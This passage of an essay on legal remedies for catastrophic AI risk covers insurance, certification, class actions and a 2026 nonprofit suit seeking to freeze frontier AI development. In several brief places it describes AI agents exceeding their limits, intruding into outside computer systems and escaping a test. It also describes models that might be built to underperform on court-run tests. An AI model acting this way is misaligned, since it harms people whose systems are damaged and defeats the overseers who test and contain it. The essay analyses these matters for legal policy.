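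Trout collected cases in which insurers had enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. Insurers can set premiums according to risk, leave the customer to pay part of each loss, make coverage conditional on good practice, and refuse claims when a customer has broken the terms. But Trout also found insurers that had underpriced risks to win business, encouraged customers to take precautions only for show, or helped them hide information. He concludes that insurers are most likely to reduce harm when existing incentives are too weak, especially for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers may leave a company if its product injures them, but they have less reason to leave if it endangers strangers.

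That description fits frontier AI well. Trout nevertheless expects insurers to do little about it unless lawmakers intervene. He recommends requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine claims, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they jointly own. The requirement would rule out an insurer owned by just one developer, because that developer would only be insuring itself. With joint ownership, each developer would pay for the others' disasters and want inspectors in their laboratories. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

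It would be hard to find enough money to pay the damages. The $20 billion precaution would be worthwhile only if someone stood to lose $2 trillion. The developer could pay $1 trillion, and insurers would have to cover the rest. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, had less than $1 trillion in capital for all the risks they covered, including hurricanes and earthquakes.

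Anthropic gave a similar warning in its October 2026 prospectus. According to Nolan, it told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any one insurer, or even the whole industry, could cover. EconoTimes reports that the company also doubted whether insurers had the expertise. Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over omissions, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it is consistent with the company's experience of much smaller losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns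 its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that the company couldn't buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits, and adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Self-insurance gives no outsider a reason to inspect the company. Insurers say they lack data on past AI losses. Semafor compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers lost heavily before learning to raise prices and narrow their coverage. That is encouraging for common losses such as data breaches, but insurers can't learn to price catastrophes by paying for several of them, and narrower coverage would leave out catastrophic harm, which matters most.

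A government could cover the largest losses itself. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after an accident, and it caps their total liability, currently at about $16 billion. Weil objects that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims but not if it is to prevent disasters. He is right that a free guarantee would further weaken developers' incentive to take precautions. The government could charge developers for the guarantee according to their risk, but it would then need inspectors who could measure that risk. If it had them, it might as well require the precautions directly.

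### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball would rely less on lawsuits. Under his proposal, the government would authorize several private organizations to certify frontier developers. A developer could volunteer to meet a higher standard of care and let one of these organizations check its work. In return, it would be protected from tort suits over what users did with its models.

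The certifiers would examine whole companies, because the most advanced model changes too quickly for a law to define. They could look at how a company tests its models (including those it uses only internally), watches for misuse and secures its training data. Ball thinks competing certifiers would adapt faster than a government agency. They could also pass safety information between companies that fear an antitrust suit if they exchange it directly.

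Certification avoids several of the problems with damages. A certifier can act before anyone is hurt, doesn't have to prove who caused an accident, and can tell a developer in advance what it must do. Courts would still hear claims under consumer protection and civil rights laws, and a developer would presumably remain liable if its model caused harm without a user misusing it.

The weak point of Ball's proposal is its assumption that developers will accept strict oversight to avoid liability, since a judgment-proof developer has little to fear from liability for a catastrophe. In the example, full protection from catastrophe suits would be worth at most $10 billion to the developer. If certification required the $20 billion precaution, the developer would join only if protection from ordinary suits was worth at least another $10 billion. Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier,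 and Ball's safeguards against this rely on the government to notice when a certifier's standards are too low.

People harmed by misuse, such as victims of voice-cloning fraud, could no longer bring a class action against a certified developer. That exchange could be worthwhile if certification prevented enough fraud, but only the developer would get to choose it.

### What a class action adds to an ordinary tort suit

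A class action helps most with Shavell's third condition, whether anyone will sue. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and damages files on two million computers, and each owner pays $100 for repairs. Hardly anyone would sue individually over $100, but a class could claim $200 million, even if none of the owners had accepted the developer's terms of service. If the agent did the same thing to every computer, class certification might also be fairly easy.

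The class would also help with Weil's idea, because larger compensation allows larger punitive damages. Nine times $200 million in compensation is $1.8 billion, the amount the example requires for each near miss. Anthropic's settlement shows that a class can get a frontier developer to pay that much. In a single owner's suit, a jury could probably award no more than $900 in punitive damages.

But the lawyers would represent the computer owners, not the people a worse accident might kill. They could settle for $150 million and a fee, and neither side would have a reason to ask what else the escaped agent could have done. The judge would ask whether the settlement was fair to the class. A near miss that damaged only a handful of computers might affect too few owners to form a class, even if it revealed a greater danger.

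A class action would add much less for the catastrophe itself. Claims for deaths and destroyed businesses are large enough to bring individually, and combining them doesn't give the developer any more money. If victims with $10 trillion in losses shared $1 trillion, they would get ten cents on the dollar. Bankruptcy could divide the money in much the same way, as it will for Character.AI's creditors. A class can't collect damages for such a disaster before it happens, so the remedy that could protect its members is an injunction.

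## Private suits that ask courts to stop AI development before harm occurs

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking an injunction to prevent an AI catastrophe. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works through the courts to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology.

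The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
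- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Their main evidence for the danger is that in 2026 several companies' AI agents exceeded their limits and got into outside computer systems.

### The order the nonprofits want

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the requested order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint. It would also bar them from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. They could keep selling their current models.

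Bot Mutiny reported that by November 13 no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. On November 18, Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) mentioned no ruling either. Filing a complaint doesn't pause development, so the nonprofits would need a preliminary injunction to freeze it while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant one, a judge weighs their chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

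States have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). That motion was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

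After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion probably didn't cause the pause, because Fortune had reported the pause on September 26, two days before news of the motion. The pause may help OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary.

### What the nonprofits avoid by not suing as a class

Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and the nonprofits are asking only for an injunction. They don't need a certified class, because California's supreme court held in its 2017 ruling on public injunctions that one plaintiff can request such an order without representing anyone else. The nonprofits therefore don't have to show predominance or prove how a model affected each user. They can also sue before a catastrophe, after which damages might be worth little.

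A judge would decide the case without a jury. If the four nonprofits lost, the result would normally bind only them, so another group could sue. But nobody would check a settlement on the public's behalf. The nonprofits could generally drop their suit in return for modest promises, without the review that a class settlement gets.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004 anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Some law firms abused this by sending small businesses demands for money over trivial violations. Voters then limited private suits to people and organizations that had "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice.

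The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with threats from the companies' models, according to ABC News. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' group had spent 200 to 250 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy. Money spent on the lawsuit itself can't support such a claim.

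The companies can reply that an organization founded to work on AI safety hasn't diverted anything by doing that work, an argument that is strongest against the Alliance for Secure AI. The companies can also ask which of them caused which expense, since concern about AI in general might have led to the same work.

The choice of a state court matters because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court by choosing to campaign against something. The companies would struggle to move the case to federal court, since it rests on state law and most of them are based in California. Losing a few hundred hours of staff time may therefore be enough to get a California judge to consider the risk of human extinction. The judge may still hesitate to issue such a sweeping order over a small loss.

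### Whether building a model is unlawful or unfair

A business practice that breaks another law can also violate the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which California law defines broadly to include threats to health and interference with the use of property.

Of the five practices, hacking fits existing law best. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the most serious incident, from July. The plaintiffs should have little trouble proving that it happened, but California's computer crime statute generally requires a person to act knowingly, and OpenAI can say that nobody there intended the intrusion. The incidents also give a judge more reason to order better containment of current models than to prohibit future ones.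 No statute prohibits developing AI that is smarter than people, so the nonprofits' claim against that practice depends almost entirely on nuisance law or on the word "unfair".

California courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the plaintiff isn't a competitor. One test weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. For AI, the result would depend on the probability of a disaster, which nobody knows. Suppose a freeze would cost society $500 billion in lost benefits and prevent a disaster that would do $10 trillion in harm. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $100 billion and the freeze isn't worthwhile. At 25%, the expected harm is $2.5 trillion and the freeze is easily worthwhile.

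Another test is whether the practice violates a policy found in a particular law. The companies could point to SB 53, in which California's legislature regulated frontier developers but did not ban anything. That would not be a complete defense. The state's supreme court has held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has expressly permitted, but that the legislature does not permit conduct merely by failing to ban it.

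### An order that a judge could supervise

A company that violates an injunction can be in contempt of court, so the order must state clearly what the company has to avoid. "More capable" isn't clear enough, because a new model might write better code than the old one but give worse medical advice. A developer can also make an existing model more capable without further training, by letting it work longer on each problem or connecting it to new tools. The most capable system a company had on November 12 may have been an unreleased one that only its employees could identify.

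A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. The judge could instead appoint an expert to run a fixed set of tests on every new model, although a developer would then have a reason to build models that underperform on those tests.

The restriction on AI-led research has a similar problem. If an AI system proposes 100 experiments and an engineer approves them all after a quick look, it is hard to say who is directing the research. An order could require a named employee to review and sign off on each experiment, but the employee might sign without reviewing them carefully.

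A court could supervise the order Florida requested more easily than the one the eight states requested. A judge can check whether OpenAI has hired an independent overseer, but experts don't agree on how to test whether a model is aligned with human values.

### Class injunctions and public nuisance claims

Users could sue as a class under Rule 23(b)(2) for an order halting a new model's training. The rule covers cases where the defendant "has acted or refused to act on grounds that apply generally to the class". Such an order would easily meet that requirement, because a developer can't halt training for some people and continue it for others. A private person could also sue directly for public nuisance.

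| Question | Unfair competition suit | Federal injunction class | Private suit for public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the plaintiff show in order to sue? | Lost money or property | A real and immediate threat of harm | An injury different in kind from the public's |
| Does a judge have to certify a class? | No | Yes | No |
| Whom does a defeat normally bind? | The plaintiffs | Every class member | The plaintiff |

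The threat requirement comes from *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Police officers had put Adolph Lyons in a chokehold during a traffic stop, and he wanted an order restricting the practice. The Supreme Court held that he could seek damages for the incident but not an injunction, because he hadn't shown that officers were likely to choke him again. Someone who fears a future AI model would have even more trouble, because they haven't been injured yet and can't say when they are likely to be.

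A class of users would also be divided, since many want better models as soon as possible and a few have sued over the alleged slowdown. A judge might well find that a handful of worried users can't adequately represent hundreds of millions of others, who would have no automatic right to opt out. The nonprofits avoid that conflict by suing only on their own behalf, though an order in their favor would still affect everyone.

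Unlike a class, which needs a shared injury, a private plaintiff suing over a public nuisance must have suffered a harm that the public has not, so a threat to everyone equally is a poor basis for the suit. Public officials are exempt from this requirement and have brought the most important recent cases. Ten California cities and counties won a judgment against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant to regulate lawful products. If other courts agree, the nonprofits could lose the main law on which their "unlawful" claim depends.

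### The objections and the companies' own warnings

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are skeptical that anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster. One reason is that courts usually require more than a speculative risk. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its nonprofit partners respond with the companies' own statements, which a court can generally admit as evidence against the company that made them. Their complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a warning by Musk about "civilization destruction".

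These quotations make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they are much weaker evidence about the danger of any particular model. Amodei's estimate covers anything the industry might do, and Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. A judge deciding whether to stop Google's next model would need to know how much danger that model adds.

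Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the case for this injunction is much harder to make. He objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of AI as a complete lack of control, although society allows aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict perfectly. The comparison partly helps the nonprofits, since new airliners and medicines need government approval before they go on sale.

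Another objection is that judges lack the expertise to set AI policy, and that elected legislators should do it. California judges can decline to hear unfair competition claims that would draw them into running a complex industry. Courts can appoint experts, but an expert can't decide how much risk the public should accept. The nonprofits can answer that the legislature wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly so that courts could deal with new kinds of misconduct. They can add that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and that the White House accord several of the companies signed in September carries no penalties. A plaintiff in a separate federal suit against OpenAI wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* of being "not comfortable leaving such important decisions to this president or this Congress". The November elections weaken this answer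 somewhat, because Democrats want to regulate AI and have won control of Congress, and a judge could reasonably wait to see what they do.

A California order would also affect users and investors everywhere. Four of the five companies have their headquarters in California, so the state's interest is easy to defend, but SpaceX is based in Texas and can argue that California law doesn't govern what it builds there. The companies could also argue that federal law preempts California's. All other developers, including those in China, would remain free to continue, and the Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation for fear of falling behind China.

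Suing all five companies together answers an objection OpenAI raised when Florida sued it alone. The company said it favored policies "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits argue that competition pushes each developer toward more capable models, and an order against all five would ease that pressure among them. It would also reduce their antitrust risk, because they would be stopping on a judge's orders rather than by agreement with one another.

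### When courts have restrained a technology early

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over genetic engineering. In the early 1980s, scientists at the University of California planned to spray potato plants with bacteria they had altered to reduce frost damage. The test would have been one of the first releases of a genetically engineered organism. The Foundation on Economic Trends, an advocacy group, sued the federal agency that had approved the test, and in 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked it. In 1985 an appeals court upheld that part of his order because the agency had not properly studied the environmental risks, but it lifted his broader ban on approving similar experiments. The scientists ran their test in 1987.

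The nonprofits could cite this ruling as proof that a small group can delay a new technology before anyone is hurt, but it depended on a federal statute that required the agency to study the risks first. Because the agency's study was inadequate, Sirica did not have to decide that the bacteria were dangerous. No comparable statute requires a study before a company trains an AI model.

Illinois courts went further in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine, with permits from state regulators. Experts testified that the ground could sink and release the chemicals, and the state supreme court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste. It held that judges can act before a disaster happens if it is highly probable. Wilsonville's experts could explain how the site would fail, while AI researchers disagree about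 whether and how a catastrophe would occur.

Fear of extinction has already failed as a basis for an injunction. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled against them in 2010, holding that speculative fear did not give them standing. The collider's scientists had studied the black hole risk and rejected it, whereas some of the AI companies' leaders say the danger from AI is real. That difference would help the nonprofits, but a judge still wouldn't know how likely the danger is.

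Higher courts have tended to narrow sweeping orders. In 1974 a federal judge closed a Minnesota ore-processing plant that was discharging asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. An appeals court suspended the closure within days. It later agreed that the potential danger justified an order, even without proof that the fibers in the water had made anyone ill. But it gave the company a reasonable time to start disposing of its waste on land. In 2010 the Supreme Court reversed a nationwide ban on planting a genetically engineered alfalfa, partly because regulators might have been able to allow limited planting safely.

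An open-ended freeze would be less likely to survive an appeal than an order that required outside testing before each new model or stopped one developer until it fixed a known containment failure. The nonprofits might accept such an order as a compromise, but it would let the companies keep building the more capable systems that the suit is meant to prevent.
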